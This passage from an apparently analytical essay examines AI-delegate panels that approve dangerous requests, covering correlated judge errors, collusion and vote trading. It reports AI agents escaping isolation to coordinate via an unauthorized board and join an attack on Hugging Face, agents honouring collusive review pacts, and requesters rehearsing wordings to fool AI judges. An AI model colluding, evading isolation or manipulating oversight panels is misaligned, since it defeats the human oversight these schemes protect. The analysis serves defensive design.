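The company behind a popular model would then have a lot of power over the panel. If 60% of delegates ran on one company's model and the company secretly made it approve everything, a 12-of-15 panel would let through about 9% of bad requests. This matters most when the requester is an AI company asking to release more agents. The draw should exclude delegates that run on the requester's models and limit every other company to a few seats.

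### Delegates that make the same mistakes

Honest delegates from different companies might still be wrong about the same requests. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if two approvers' errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. If each wrongly approves a share p of bad requests, then

chance that both err = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two AI delegates each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both err at once 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 1.7%, nearly seven times as often.

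Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the models share many of their errors. In one set of tests, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. These percentages do not translate directly into ρ, because a delegate that must approve or refuse has only one way to be wrong. The relevant measure is how often two delegates err on the same request.

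In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of model similarity that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When nine models judged other models' answers, each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A requester could exploit this by having a model similar to the delegates write the request.

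Two studies from 2026 measured ρ for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

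Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by having them pick the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company.

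Both studies convert ρ into an effective number of independent judges, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for a panel of n:

| Panel | Average ρ | Effective number of judges | Chance that two approvers both err, if each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | All of them | 0.25% |
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 1.2% |
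| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.1% |
| Three leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 2.9% |

At a ρ of 0.3, a panel of 15 would be worth about 2.9 independent judges, and even an unlimited panel would be worth only 3.3. Enlarging the panel to 60 would therefore help against an attacker who controls part of the register, but hardly at all against shared mistakes.

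The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict a panel's accuracy. Estimating how often 12 of 15 delegates would err together requires a further assumption. In one standard model, the beta-binomial, most bad requests fool few delegates but some fool nearly all. With a 5% error rate and a ρ of 0.3, a 12-of-15 panel would let through about 0.4% of bad requests, compared with about one in ten trillion if errors were independent.

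The correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are less reliable because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The paper suggests that the models make similar errors because they learn from much the same internet text, receive similar training on human feedback, and share a basic design.

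People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer than AI models do. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators on three sets of questions ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, about twice those for the nine models. Replacing human approvers with AI agents could therefore weaken a threshold scheme even if k and n stay the same. Gekker and colleagues warn more generally that traditional security measures may not be enough as AI systems act more autonomously.

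No one has measured ρ for delegates that judge dangerous requests. It might be lower than in these tests, because each delegate would have its own instructions and could look for its own evidence. It might also be higher, because the tests used ordinary questions, whereas a malicious requester would word his request to fool as many delegates as possible. Anyone can buy access to the popular models, so he could try thousands of versions in private until he found one that they all approved, which he could not do with a panel of people.

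Private instructions make rehearsal less reliable, because the requester cannot copy instructions he has not seen. Mixing strong and weak models may also help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from rival companies. For the most dangerous requests, a better way to mix judges would be to reserve a few seats for people and require at least one of them to approve.

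### Whether delegates would collude

Delegates could also approve a bad request on purpose. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent AI systems. Developers can train systems differently, give them different information and separate tasks, and reward each for exposing the others' errors. A conspiracy among such systems would be fragile because one member could reveal it.

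If a plot needs approval from 12 AI delegates and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. If each has a 30% chance, that rises to 99%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the opposite in a 2022 essay. He wrote that playing AI systems off against one another will stop working once they can predict one another by reasoning about each other's code. Two such systems could agree on a plan without exchanging a message, so isolating them would not prevent this. They might each expect to gain more by cooperating with each other than by serving the people who built them.

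Much of the disagreement is about what the delegates would be like. Yudkowsky's argument requires delegates that have goals of their own, care about what happens after the vote, and can predict each other accurately. Drexler thinks developers can get superhuman answers from systems that do one bounded task and have no lasting goals. If he is right, a delegate that examines one request and then stops has little to gain from conspiring. But developers cannot yet verify what goals a model has, so relying on his view to keep a panel safe would be risky.

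*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) offers some support for both sides. Collusion is easier when agents are alike, meet repeatedly and have similar goals, and versions of one model are more likely to arrive at the same plan without communicating. The paper recommends using models from different companies, bringing in new agents and shuffling the groups. A random draw already shuffles the groups thoroughly. With 40,000 delegates on the register, a delegate would serve with any particular other delegate on only about one in every 2,900 of its panels.

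The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives some idea of what agents do when their isolation fails. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test and meant them to work separately. METR's August 2026 report found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

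If 58% of a register behaved like those 700 agents, a 12-of-15 panel would let through about 7% of bad requests. This comparison is pessimistic because one company ran all the agents and had reduced their safeguards for research, so they had little of the variety that Drexler recommends. The other 500 or so did not join the attack, but that alone does not show they would have reported it.

The incident does count against relying on isolation. Delegates would be harder to isolate than the test agents, because a delegate has to consult outside sources to check a request. Any website where it can post a question could carry a message to another delegate. Each delegate could instead work from a fixed copy of the evidence and be able to send only its vote, but the scheme would then depend on whoever chose the evidence.

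### Principals who trade votes

Principals might trade approvals themselves. A company that wants to release a risky model could promise that its delegate will approve a laboratory's risky experiment if the laboratory's delegate approves the release. Such trades can let a minority in a parliament win something it cares about deeply, but they defeat the purpose of a vote on a safety panel, because a traded approval is not evidence of whether the action is dangerous.

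AI agents can keep bargains to favour one another. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated scientific peer review with AI agents that could agree to review each other's papers favourably. Agents running a DeepSeek model accepted only 20% of the proposed alliances, but they honoured 69% to 93% of their pacts. Enlarging the pool of reviewers diluted this collusion, but it no longer helped once allies could bid to review one another's papers.

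The delegate scheme should never let a delegate volunteer for a panel, swap places or name its own replacement. If panels are drawn purely at random, a ring of 100 principals in a register of 40,000 would almost never hold the 12 of 15 seats needed for approval. The danger comes from large blocs. If everyone in the biotechnology industry instructed their delegates to approve each other's requests, and the industry made up 30% of the register, the bloc alone could force through about one request in 11,000. The bloc would also make honest mistakes by other delegates more dangerous, because fewer of them would have to err for a harmful request to pass.

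Trading approvals also requires trust, since a principal could promise an approval and then instruct his delegate to refuse. Software that pays for a vote only after proof that it was cast as agreed, as in a Dark DAO, would remove the need for that trust.

One advantage of AI delegates over people is that an auditor could run a copy of the delegate again, with the same instructions and evidence, to see whether it votes the same way. She could then change only the requester's name. If the vote changed, she would have good evidence of a deal. The principal would have to keep an unaltered copy of the model and show the auditor his instructions. If she leaked them, she would help the next requester rehearse a request.

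### Boycotts in place of police

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an open internet where AI agents meet with no central governing authority. An organisation's own controls do not reach the other agents there, so safety increasingly depends on shared infrastructure and collective action. If a principal in a delegate scheme acts without asking the panel, or after it has refused, the obvious collective action is a boycott, in which everyone else refuses to deal with the violator.

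Medieval merchants faced a similar problem. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of trade at the Champagne fairs in France, where merchants from distant towns dealt with strangers and no state could easily pursue a cheat across borders. In their model, a private judge keeps a record of disputes. Before making a deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other party has failed to pay an earlier judgment. If the other party then cheats him, he can complain, and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot seize anything, but he records a merchant's refusal to pay, and others stop trading honestly with that merchant.

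In the model, merchants also have a reason to pay the fee to check beforehand, because only those who do can bring a complaint.

A delegate scheme could copy much of this. A public record would list principals who had acted without approval and companies that had knowingly served them. Cloud providers, DNA suppliers and insurers would check the record before signing each contract, which their AI agents could do almost for free. An insurer could refuse to cover a supplier that had not checked, as the judge refuses to hear a merchant who did not ask.

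The boycott deters a violation if it costs the violator more than he gains. Suppose that d is the chance, from one year to the next, that he will still need to deal with the others. Leaving out interest, the boycott works if

one-off gain < [d / (1 − d)] × yearly value of the dealings

If the dealings are worth $1 million a year and d is 0.9, the boycott costs the violator $9 million. That would deter someone who could gain $5 million by breaking the rule, but not someone who could gain $20 million. If d is 0.5, the cost falls to $1 million.

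A violator can also avoid the boycott by returning under a new name, which brings back the Sybil problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that when new names are easy to create, everyone must distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because most newcomers are honest. It also cites a proof that no reputation system that treats all members symmetrically can withstand false identities. Some systems that favour particular members can withstand them, but somebody has to decide whom to favour.

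Each supplier also has a reason to break the boycott, since a customer whom everyone else refuses will pay more. As with DNA orders, the violator may need only one supplier outside the arrangement. The others could boycott that supplier too, but this would put pressure on it only if it depended on their business.

When d is zero, a boycott does not hurt the violator. This is true of a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and nearly true of a state that makes its own chips and medicines. A company might also expect the forbidden action to make it so powerful that the boycotters would soon have to deal with it again. A merchant at his last fair could also cheat without fearing a boycott, but he could rob only the people he traded with that week. To stop someone who does not need to deal with others afterward, the gate must control something he needs for the action itself.
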